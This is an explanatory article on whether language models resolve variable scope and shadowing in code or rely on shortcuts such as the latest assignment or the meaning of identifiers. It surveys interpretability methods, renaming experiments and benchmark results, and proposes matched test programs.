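# How language models represent variable binding and lexical scope in code

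## What a repeated identifier refers to, and how a transformer could find out

In a computer program, a name such as `x` or `total` can occur many times and refer to different things. Every programming language has rules that determine what each occurrence refers to, and the software that translates and runs programs applies them exactly. A language model has no such rules built in. It learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it processes a program as another sequence of text fragments. It may have learned the rules during training, or it may have learned something simpler, such as that the value to report is usually the one written most recently beside the same name. Both give the same answer on most code, so a model's success on ordinary code is weak evidence about which it has learned.

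### Scope and the search for a definition

Programmers call a name written in code an identifier. A binding associates an identifier with what it stands for, and the scope of the binding is the part of the program where that association applies; the Racket documentation's *Identifiers and Binding*, which covers a language in the Lisp family, gives the definitions in almost those words. A definition is a place where the program introduces a name or assigns to it, and a use is a place where the program reads it. In this Python program `x` has two of each:

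```python
x = 1

def f():
    x = 2
    return x

y = x
```

After the program runs, `y` is 1 and calling `f()` returns 2, because two different variables are named `x`. The assignment on line 4 creates a variable local to the function `f`. Inside `f`, it shadows, or hides, the module-level variable (a module is roughly a Python file). The simple rule "take the latest assignment in the text" wrongly gives 2 for `y`, because `x = 2` is the assignment nearest the last line. Another simple rule, "take the first assignment", wrongly gives 1 for `f()`.

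Name resolution is the work of finding out what a use refers to. It starts in the innermost scope around the use and moves outwards until it meets a definition of the name, or, as the Python documentation's *Execution model* has it, it takes the nearest enclosing scope. Jain and Choppella (2025), in *SimpliPy*, wrote the search out as a procedure that students can follow with pencil and paper. Their idealised machine keeps an environment, a table of names and current values, for the module and for each function call, and links each environment to a parent. To look up a name:

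1. Look in the environment of the code that is running.
2. If the name is missing there, look in the parent environment, then in that one's parent, and so on outwards.
3. Look last in the module's environment. (Python itself then tries its built-in names.)
4. If the name is nowhere along that path, stop with an error.

For `return x`, the search ends at step 1, with the local variable. For `y = x`, it starts and ends in the module. It does not enter `f` because it only moves outwards, which the latest-assignment rule does not account for. The parent of a function call is the environment where the function was defined, regardless of which code calls it. The scope is lexical because the layout of the text determines it.

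In Python, a name can't always be resolved by reading from top to bottom, because an assignment anywhere in a function makes the name local throughout that function. If `f` began with `print(x)`, above `x = 2`, calling it would raise an `UnboundLocalError` instead of printing 1. Jain and Choppella's machine enters every local name in the new environment at the start of the call, with a marker for "no value yet", so the search stops at the local `x`.

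In *A Theory of Name Resolution*, Neron, Tolmach and colleagues describe name resolution in a way that covers many languages. They distinguish occurrences by name and position, so the `x` on line 4 and the `x` on line 5 are separate objects, and they draw a graph in which each scope points to its parent. Resolving a use means finding a path from it to a definition. The use on line 5 has two paths, one straight to line 4 and one through the parent scope to line 1. A definition in the current scope ranks above any step to the parent, so the use resolves to line 4. On this account, shadowing is the ranking of one path above another. The use on line 7 has only one path, which leads to line 1, so it needs no ranking, even though the latest-assignment rule gets it wrong.

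### One variable or two

Small edits change the value of `y` and leave most of the text alone. Suppose `f` declares `x` global and the program calls `f` before the last line:

```python
x = 1

def f():
    global x
    x = 2
    return x

f()
y = x
```

Now `y` is 2. The `global` line makes every `x` in `f` refer to the module-level variable, so `x = 2` reassigns that variable instead of creating a new one. Without the line `f()`, the body of the function would never run and `y` would be 1, although every `x` in the program would still refer to the same variable.

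Python also reassigns in places where someone used to other languages would expect shadowing.

```python
x = 1
if True:
    x = 2
y = x
```

This sets `y` to 2. The Python documentation counts modules, function bodies and class definitions as blocks with names of their own, and the indented body of an `if` is not among them. In JavaScript the outcome of much the same program depends on a keyword:

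```js
var x = 1;
if (true) {
  let x = 2;
}
var y = x;
```

Here `y` is 1. *Block statement*, a page on the web developers' reference site MDN, explains that a variable declared with `let` inside braces exists only inside them, while `var` is not confined to them and writes to the variable outside. If the one `let` were changed to `var`, `y` would be 2.

The question "what is `y`?" has three parts: which variable the name refers to at that point in the code, which assignment to that variable reaches that point, and what value the assignment stored. Scope rules determine the variable. The assignment depends on the order in which statements run. Compiler writers use the term "reaching definition" for an assignment that may still be in effect at a given use.

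| Program | Variable that `x` names in the last line | Assignment that reaches it | `y` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | module-level `x` | `x = 1` | 1 |
| `global x`, with a call to `f` | module-level `x` | `x = 2` | 2 |
| `global x`, no call | module-level `x` | `x = 1` | 1 |
| Python `if` | module-level `x` | `x = 2` | 2 |
| JavaScript `let` in braces | outer `x` | `x = 1` | 1 |

The last line refers to the outer variable in every row. The rows differ in whether the other assignment also sets that variable and whether that assignment runs.

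*Semantics-Preserving Compilers via Operadic Algebras and Factorization Algebras* (2026) distinguishes variable, assignment and value in its notation. Its compiler resolves a local name to one memory slot by searching a stack of scopes from the top. The slot holds a pair consisting of the variable's current value and the number of writes since the variable was created. If the slot for `x` holds (2, 0), the statement `x = x + 1` changes it to (3, 1), while `x = 2` would change it to (2, 1), which records a new assignment with the same value. When a test asks a model for a variable's value, a correct answer does not show which assignment the model picked, or even which variable, unless each assignment stores a different value.

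With closures, one parameter in the text can become several variables in the running program. A closure is a function together with the variables around the place that created it, and it keeps the variables themselves, not copies of their values. In MDN's *Closures*, a function `makeAdder(x)` returns another function that adds `x` to its argument. Calling `makeAdder(5)` and `makeAdder(10)` gives two adders, which turn 2 into 7 and 12 respectively, because each call creates its own `x`. MDN also devotes a section to a common mistake in which a loop attaches help messages to three form fields and every field shows the last message, because `var` made one variable for all three. A plain Python function that reads a module-level variable similarly uses the variable's value at the time of the call. An example in the Python documentation sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, sets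 `i` to 42 and then calls the function, which prints 42.

### Renaming and capture

A programmer can rename a variable without changing what the program does, provided the change covers every occurrence of that variable and no others. This is called alpha-renaming. *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus* (Selinger, 2008) gives a small example from the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language of functions: λx.x² and λy.y² both denote the function that squares its argument. In the original program, changing `x` to `z` on lines 4 and 5 leaves `y` at 1 and `f()` at 2. It also makes the program easier for a reader who ignores scope, because the latest assignment to `x` is now the right one for `y`.

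Renaming can go wrong when the new name is already taken. Suppose the module-level variable were named `w` and `f` returned `x + w`, which is 3. Renaming `w` to `x` everywhere would change the last line of `f` to return `x + x`, which is 4, because the `x` that replaced `w` now refers to the local variable. This is called capture, and Selinger's solution is to first give the local variable a fresh name.

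Erdweg, van der Storm and Dai (2014), in *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)*, examined nine tools that translate a small questionnaire language into Java or web code. Most were written by experts who had built the underlying systems, yet eight of the nine were vulnerable to variable capture. Naming a question `container` was enough to break some of them. Some of the resulting programs failed to compile, which at least made the error visible, but others ran and silently skipped questions when they saved the answers. A language model that edits code can make the same mistake.

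### Tokens, attention and repeated names

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols). A short identifier such as `x` is usually a single token. At each token position the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which each layer reads from and adds its result to. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs, so all the `x`s in the example begin alike, apart from their position. The information that the `x` on line 5 is local must come from elsewhere in the text.

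Attention heads bring it there. A head copies information from the residual stream at some positions into the residual stream at another. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, with $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$, a head adds at position $i$ the amount

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{i,j} W_V x_j .$$

The weights $A_{i,j}$ set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ set what the head reads there and how it writes the result. A head can therefore look for one thing and copy another, which is useful for resolving names. In these models information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, which makes Python's rule about late assignments hard to apply. When the model processes the `x` in `print(x)`, the assignment below that makes it local has not yet appeared, so the vector at that position can at best encode a prediction. Any correction has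 to happen at a later token.

The best-studied mechanism for using a repeated token is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define by its behaviour on random text. If token A was followed by B earlier and A occurs again, the head raises the probability of B. This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, writes into the vector at B a record that A came just before. At the second A, the later head attends to the position that carries this record and copies B. One layer would not be enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the second A have no information in common at the start. To find induction heads, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) runs a model on repeated sequences of random tokens and scores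 each head from 0 to 1.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens this circuit to variable binding in a classical computer, because one component stores a token's identity in a set place, another retrieves it later, and the procedure is the same whatever the token. The comparison is fair as far as retrieval goes. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for the role of induction heads in small models but mostly correlational evidence in large ones. Later experiments intervened on larger models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), blocking the characteristic attention pattern in 1% of the induction heads of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, hurt performance about as much as switching those heads off entirely. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) comes closer to variables.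 Its prompts state where two people with different names live, and the model has to give the city of one of them. In the small model OLMo 1B, accuracy fell by 32.0 percentage points without the previous-token heads and by 17.6 without the induction heads, compared with 6.0 when random heads were removed. The same search found no specific circuit in a related model, OLMoE, so the result may not hold for other models. These experiments test whether a model can retrieve what goes with a name or token, but none of them makes it choose between two definitions of the same name.

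### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, to predict some property of that input. In the running example, one might train a probe on the vector at each `x` to predict whether that `x` is local or module-level. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it, and the probe may be relying on something correlated with scope, such as indentation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a stronger procedure, iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a linear probe, remove the directions it relies on from the activations, train another probe on what remains, and repeat. If the model's own performance then drops, it was probably using the information.

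Activation patching, or interchange intervention, directly tests whether a model uses the information it encodes. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is" twice, once normally and once with a single component's activation replaced by the stored one from the France prompt. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carried information that the answer depends on. What a patch can reveal depends on how the two inputs differ. Patching between two copies of the running example with different numbers on line 1 would show where the value travels in the model. To find where the model represents scope, the inputs should differ only in scope. The JavaScript program above provides such a pair, because changing `let` to `var` inside the braces changes the correct `y` from 1 to 2 without changing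 any of the numbers in the code.

### Candidate strategies

The simplest candidate is same-token matching, which is what induction heads do. If we append `x =` to the original program and have a model continue, the two earlier occurrences of `x =`, one followed by 1 and the other by 2, match equally well. Matching therefore needs a tie-breaker, and the obvious ones are positional, such as taking the first match or the latest. A subtler positional rule takes the latest assignment at the same indentation as the use. That rule gets both `y` and `f()` right in the original program without representing scope, so the variants are useful for distinguishing it from scope tracking.

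A model might instead give a name and its value the same internal tag, which researchers call a binding ID, and use the tag to look up the value. This helps when variables have different names. If two variables are both named `x`, each has its own tag, and the model still needs some other way to choose between them. If the tags record only the order in which the name-value pairs appeared, the model is still relying on position.

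The remaining candidate is real scope resolution: find the variable by searching outwards, then find the assignment to it that reaches the use.

| Strategy | `f()`, original | `y`, original | `y`, `global x` and call | `y`, Python `if` | `y`, JavaScript `let` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-token matching alone | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| First assignment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
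| Latest assignment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latest at same indentation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared tag alone | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Scope resolution and reaching assignment | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A model can use more than one method of finding what an identifier refers to. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs made only of assignments such as `b = 8` and `q = b`, so their result concerns retrieval and not scope. For a long stretch of training, the model answered with the number on the first or second line, which gave 56% accuracy. Later it learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy passed 99.9%. Patching showed that when the answer was on the first line, the finished model still often took it straight from there.

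## Renaming identifiers to see what the model relies on

A model can sometimes answer a question about code without looking up a variable, because programmers choose names that describe what the code does. Alpha-renaming shows how much a model depends on these names. It changes the names but not the program's behavior, so if the model's answers get worse, something about the old names was helping. The test needs only the model's answers, so researchers can run it on commercial models whose activations they can't see.

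### How the test works

This function adds up a list of numbers, and `total([2, 3, 4])` returns 9:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result = result + price
    return result
```

Here is the same function with misleading names:

```python
def largest(values):
    best = 0
    for value in values:
        best = best + value
    return best
```

`largest([2, 3, 4])` also returns 9. A model that answers 4 has probably followed the names. The full test goes like this:

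1. Choose a question that the code alone can answer, such as what the function returns for a given input.
2. Find the names that can safely change. Parameters and local variables usually qualify. Functions from an outside library do not, and neither do names that the program looks up as text while it runs.
3. Pick new names and rename each variable consistently, avoiding capture.
4. Run both versions on the same inputs to confirm that they agree.
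5. Ask the model the same question about each version, and compare its accuracy over many programs.

The new names affect how to interpret a drop in accuracy. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) renames the most frequently used variable in a half-written function in three ways: with a name proposed by the language model CodeBERT, with `VAR_0`, or with a random string of letters and digits. CodeBERT's name keeps the code looking natural. `VAR_0` removes the original name's meaning. A random string does too, but it also makes the text unusual, which could hurt a model for reasons unrelated to meaning. Misleading names add a false clue, so they are best compared with neutral names.

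The task also affects what renaming shows. When a model summarises a program's purpose, the names may contain information that is nowhere else in the code, so the model can reasonably do worse without them. Predicting the program's output is a stricter test because the code determines the answer. Comments, type annotations and docstrings (the descriptions at the top of Python functions) can also reveal the answer. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), which tests whether models can work out the types of Haskell functions, also replaces each type name with a letter and a number.

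### Swapped built-in functions

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) ran an early and severe version of the test in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. They put a line such as `len, print = print, len` above a Python function. After that line, `print(x)` returns the length of `x` and `len(x)` prints `x`. For each of 1,000 functions with docstrings from public repositories, they paired the original body, which the swap made incorrect, with a corrected body that exchanged the two names. They measured which body a model assigned a higher probability, given the swap line, the function's first line and the docstring.

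Every model tested this way preferred the wrong body every time. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the larger models preferred it more strongly, an example of inverse scaling (performance that gets worse as models grow). But Salesforce's CodeGen models, trained on code, showed little trend, and the larger of two OpenAI Codex models did better than the smaller. Chat models had to pick the correct program from a pair. Anthropic's models scored 10–18%, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, scored under 4%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so these models were systematically choosing the familiar code.

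Some later models do no better. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, report scores of 1.65% for gpt-4o-mini and 2.80% for gpt-4.1-nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised gpt-4.1-nano's score to 14.35% but hardly changed gpt-4o-mini's. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set. The 2023 failure was therefore not a fixed limit of language models, and training a model to reason seems to have mattered more than asking it to.

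In Python, the swap line creates module-level variables named `len` and `print`, which shadow the built-in functions. Each later use of `len` therefore has two candidate definitions, much as in experiments that redefine a language's own operators. However, the wrong function body is also more ordinary text, and a model can prefer it for that reason alone, so the preference doesn't show which function the model took `len` to be.

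### Predicting output without the usual names

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) tested code summarization and output prediction on the same two collections of Python code. ClassEval contains classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest solutions, where names are typically about two characters long.

Summaries depended heavily on names when the names were descriptive. When GPT-4o graded summaries of ClassEval classes out of 100, renaming lowered its own score from 87.3 to 58.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game under its original names, but after renaming it only described grid updates line by line. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's score fell by only 3.3 points and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. One would expect any reader's summaries to score lower after losing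 information about the program's purpose.

Le and colleagues tested output prediction on only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each one five times. They renamed identifiers in four ways: numbered placeholders such as `var1`, long lookalike strings, terms from an unrelated field such as `glucagon_d6`, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

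| Code and model | Original | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval, Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
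| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming lowered accuracy in 31 of the 32 comparisons, though many of the differences are small, and a single ClassEval program changes the score by 2.7 points. Lookalike names gave the lowest score in six of the eight rows. This suggests that false meanings are not the main problem, because misleading names would otherwise do the most damage. Lookalike names have no meaning, but they are hard to tell apart, and a model that confuses two of them retrieves the wrong variable's value. Part of the drop may therefore come from a failure to match names with values rather than from reliance on what names mean.

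Memory is another possible explanation, because familiar names seem to help some models recall memorised answers. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs, and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike names and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output.

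Newer models differ widely in how much renaming affects them. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, renamed the variables in CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions, using common names taken at random from popular projects. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 99.24% to 98.37% and GPT-5 Nano's from 97.20% to 93.88%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24% to 75.75%. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score seems to have depended on the benchmark's usual wording, of which the names were only one part. The score also fell to 76.40% when the syntax was changed but the names were not, and to 76.17% on unmodified programs when the prompt added instructions about types and exceptions.

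### Names borrowed from another program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what they call "lexical superstition", which is when a model gives too much weight to the words inside identifiers. Their framework, Face/Off, replaces local identifiers with similar names, placeholders such as `var0`, or names from an unrelated "donor" program. With donor names, they can check whether the model's answer moves towards the wrong meaning those names suggest or just gets worse.

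In the clearest experiment, a model receives a piece of code and two descriptions, one of that code and one of the donor, and picks the description that fits the code.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

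With placeholders, three of the four models did as well or nearly as well as before, which means the code itself contained enough information for them. With the donor's names, their scores fell by 20 to 25 points. Losing a helpful name can't explain that drop, because the placeholders had already removed it. These are older models, and a model trained to reason might do better, as happened with the swapped functions.

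Code completion gave a similar result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86.22% of functions correctly with the original names, 89.37% with placeholders and 57.48% with the donor's names. In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the start of a function that computes the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of numbers from their mean), renamed `even_odd_count`, and continued it with code that counts even and odd numbers. This evidence is weaker than the description test because Shen and colleagues withheld the written description of the problem. With only a few lines of the body to go on, a reader might reasonably rely on the function's name to decide what to write.

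To address this kind of objection, they added a task where the model shouldn't need the name. They selected 317 variables whose type was clear from nearby code, for example because the program assigns a list to the variable, and removed comments and annotations that revealed the type. In each case, they then renamed only that variable and asked the model for its type.

| Model | Original name | Placeholder | Conflicting name |
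|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

None of the changes from the original was statistically significant, so a bad name does little harm when the answer takes few steps to work out. The task is also easy, since most of the variables hold simple types such as numbers. In the output-prediction tests, the code also determined the answer, but the model had to work through many steps, and renaming usually did some harm. Models may rely on names when the computation is long, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

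Shen and colleagues warned models that names might have been altered and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. This improved several summary scores under the donor's names, but a gap remained. Fine-tuning (further training) on code with placeholders also helped under misleading names, but made results on ordinary code somewhat worse. The small model CodeT5's score for overlap with reference summaries rose from 11.69 to 14.95 under the donor's names and fell from 22.64 to 20.85 under the original ones.

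### How people read the same code

Names can mislead human readers too, so a model's mistakes may not be unique to models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small open models with results from an earlier study of 50 computer science students. Both groups predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, in versions with original, meaningless or misleading names and in others with the order of the code scrambled.

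| Reader | Original names | Meaningless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.46% | 38.68% | 38.02% |
| Most experienced students | 40.48% | 44.00% | 55.56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |

Meaningless names made almost no difference to the two strongest models, but misleading names lowered their scores by 10 to 12 points. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals, which no model did. This may be because an obviously wrong name prompts an experienced reader to work through the code. The students' 15-point rise may also be partly chance, since they were a small subgroup of 50 undergraduates. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss was in JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python.

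Tasks that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for models trained to reason, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other models, the correlation was close to zero. On a separate set of 50 tasks, the models' average confidence in wrong answers was lower with misleading names than with meaningless ones on 26 tasks and higher on 24, so misleading names didn't consistently increase it.

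### What a misled answer reveals about name resolution

If a model predicts that `largest([2, 3, 4])` returns 4, it is wrong about what the function does, but it may still have linked every name to the right variable. For example, it can link the `best` in `return best` to the variable that the function sets to 0 and then updates, while wrongly treating that variable as the maximum. Each name in the function belongs to exactly one variable, so a model that only matches identical tokens would find the right variable every time.

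The mistakes in these studies often occur in code where every name refers to what it should, as when GPT-3.5-turbo continued `even_odd_count` with a working even-and-odd counter. Shen and colleagues also found that replacing a function's name hurt summaries more than replacing a parameter or local variable, even though the function's name appeared only 1.1 times per snippet on average. A model has almost no references to resolve for a name that occurs once, so the name's influence must come mostly from its meaning. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct deliberately scrambled JavaScript that contained planted wrong names. These names survived in every baseline run, often beside a comment that correctly described the variable. For example, a repulsive force was still named `attraction`. The model corrected such names in readable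 code.

So most of these results are evidence of reliance on names, and they leave open whether a model can choose between two definitions of the same name. Many renaming schemes make that choice easier by giving every variable its own placeholder. A renaming that tests resolution would do the reverse and make two variables share a name wherever the scope rules allow it:

```python
w = 1

def f():
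    x = 2
    return x

y = w
```

Renaming `w` to `x` is safe here because `f` never reads `w`. `y` is 1 in both versions, but the latest-assignment rule gives 1 before the renaming and 2 after it. The difference in accuracy between the two versions would measure how much the shared name affects the model. Such pairs can also serve as a control for probes. A coding agent that renames variables also has to recognise when two variables can safely share a name.

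### A transformer that cannot depend on the choice of names

Instead of measuring sensitivity to names, one can build a model that has none. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, do this for names that are interchangeable, such as the variables in a logical formula. An ordinary transformer gives each name its own learned embedding. Theirs processes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each name. In the stream for `a`, every `a` gets one special embedding and all other variables share a second one. The formula `a and not b` therefore becomes

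- `THIS and not OTHER` in the stream for `a`, and
- `OTHER and not THIS` in the stream for `b`.

If the formula changes to `c and not d`, the model processes the same two streams. All streams use the same weights. The model combines information by averaging the streams, except that at each position where a variable occurs, it keeps the vector from that variable's own stream. It scores `a` as a possible next output using the stream for `a`, and scores ordinary tokens such as `and` using the average over all streams.

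Renaming therefore only changes the order of the streams, and neither shared weights nor an average depends on order. If $M$ is the model, $x$ the input and $f$ any one-to-one exchange of names, Işık and Li prove that

$$M(f(x)) = f(M(x)).$$

In other words, renaming the input renames the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

They trained small models to find truth values that make a formula true. When the training examples always introduced the names in the same order, an ordinary transformer solved 41.57% of the test formulas and the symbol-invariant one solved 98.03%. To measure consistency, they renamed each formula in every possible way, translated the answers back to the original names and counted how many different answers remained. With $P$ renamed versions and $U$ different answers, the score is

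$$1 - \frac{U - 1}{P - 1},$$

which is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if all of them differ. The symbol-invariant model scored 1 throughout, as the proof requires. GPT-5.2 scored only about 0.01 on formulas with five variables, yet it solved 99.73% of the test formulas. This is possible because a formula can have many correct solutions, and GPT-5.2 gave different ones for different names. A model can therefore be sensitive to names and still be right.

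The guarantee has drawbacks. Computation grows in proportion to the number of names, and Işık and Li tested at most ten, while a real program may have hundreds of local variables. The model creates streams only for names in its input, so it cannot introduce new variable names, which most code writing requires. Someone also has to specify in advance which tokens are interchangeable. Because the model treats `price` and `x` alike, it cannot use the information that a well-chosen name provides.

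It also does not solve the problem of scope. The proof covers exchanges that replace a name everywhere in the input, but not renaming just one of two variables that are both named `x`. Those two variables share a stream and begin with the same embedding. The latest-assignment rule gives the same answer whether the shared name is `x` or `z`, so it passes this invariance test perfectly even though it ignores shadowing.

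## Asking models which definition applies

Researchers can test whether a model can choose between two definitions of the same name by keeping the names the same, changing something that affects scope, and asking what a particular use of the name refers to or what value it has.

### Matched pairs that differ only in scope

Take the version of the running example with a `global` line and a call to `f`, where `y` is 2:

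```python
x = 1

def f():
    global x
    x = 2
    return x

f()
y = x
```

If line 4 were `global z`, the declaration would no longer affect `x`, so `f` would create a local `x` and `y` would be 1. The two programs differ by one letter. Both contain `global`, call `f`, and assign 1 and then 2 to a variable named `x`. A model that always picks the first assignment, or always picks the latest, gets one of the two right. Both strategies score zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct.

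A single pair still leaves room for a shortcut, such as answering 2 whenever the text contains `global x`. Varying the end of the program catches that one:

| End of the program | `y` with `global x` | `y` with `global z` |
|---|---|---|
| `f()`, then `y = x` | 2 | 1 |
| `y = x`, with no call | 1 | 1 |
| `y = f()` | 2 | 2 |

On these six programs, the simple strategies do as follows:

| Strategy | Correct out of 6 | Both correct in the top row |
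|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 3 | no |
| Latest assignment | 3 | no |
| Latest at same indentation | 5 | no |
| 2 if the text contains `global x`, otherwise 1 | 4 | yes |
| Scope resolution and reaching assignment | 6 | yes |

The indentation rule gets five of the six programs right, so overall accuracy would be misleading. If a model must answer all six correctly, only the last strategy passes, and a model guessing between 1 and 2 would have a 1 in 64 chance. Moving the definition of `f` above `x = 1` in half of the sets also helps. This makes `x = 2` the first assignment in the text and `x = 1` the latest, but doesn't change any answers, because the body of `f` runs only when `f` is called. Swapping the two numbers in some sets guards against a preference for one of them.

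In the middle row, `y` is 1 in both programs, so asking for its value doesn't reveal which variable the `x` on line 5 refers to. That `x` is the module-level variable with `global x` and a local one with `global z`. A tester can check name resolution directly by asking whether the `x` on line 5 and the `x` in the last line are the same variable. The correct answer is yes with `global x` and no with `global z`.

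### Links between definitions and uses

Existing benchmarks mostly test whether a model can tell which assignments reach a use. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, took 180 functions from programming contests, in C or C++, Java and Python, and labelled which values in each function depend on which others. They identify a variable by its name and the line that assigns it, so two assignments to `x` count as separate items. In the program

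```python
x = 5
y = x + 2
z = y + 3
```

the `z` of line 3 depends directly on the `y` of line 2 and, through it, on the `x` of line 1. Each direct step links a definition to a use.

In the benchmark described in *CORE*, a poster by Xie, Zheng and colleagues, the model has to say whether one item depends on another and, if so, write out a chain of direct steps between them. In a separate task, it lists everything that a given item depends on. The prompt printed in the poster tells the model to assume that any condition could be true or false, so the correct answer includes every assignment that might reach the use, even if some don't reach it in a particular run.

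The table shows results for the 590 data dependency questions in a subset of the benchmark. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of real dependencies it finds. Answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of about 52%.

| Model | Trained to reason | Yes or no (F1) | Correct chain | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 93.2% | 86.2% | 41.9% |
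| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 88.5% | 90.4% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 83.3% | 67.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | yes | 76.9% | 69.3% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | no | 71.8% | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | no | 69.8% | 61.9% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 63.2% | 39.5% | 3.0% |

The low scores for complete lists understate how well the models identified individual sources. An item had 7.7 sources on average, and omitting one makes the list incomplete. A model that included each source 91% of the time, independently, would produce a complete list only about half the time.

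Order mattered a great deal. Models did much worse when the source came later in the text than the item that depended on it, and Claude 3.7's F1 was 49.5% lower. This happens in loops:

```python
x = 1
for i in range(2):
    y = x
    x = 2
```

`y` ends up as 2, because the second pass through the loop reads the value that line 4 stored during the first. A model that looks only for assignments above the use would answer 1. The large drop suggests that some models did something similar at least some of the time. Irrelevant code also interfered, as models did up to 5.7% better when given only the function in question instead of the whole file, even though the longer prompt named the function too.

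Answering these questions takes more than retrieving the value beside a name, since one name can have several assignments. But those assignments are usually to the same variable. Xie and colleagues excluded functions that call other functions in the same program, and an ordinary Python function has one variable per name unless it contains a comprehension or a nested function. In C and C++, an inner block can declare a name again. The analysis of what made questions harder covers function length, conditions, early exits and order, and has no separate score for shadowed names.

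Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, found far lower scores on a stricter task. They gave models a function and asked them to list the statements that data flows through from the start of the function to a chosen point. They compared the answers with the output of Joern, a program analysis tool. The table shows what share of the links in the models' answers matched Joern's.

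| Model | Java | C/C++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, with one example | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini, with one example | 10.3% | 1.8% |
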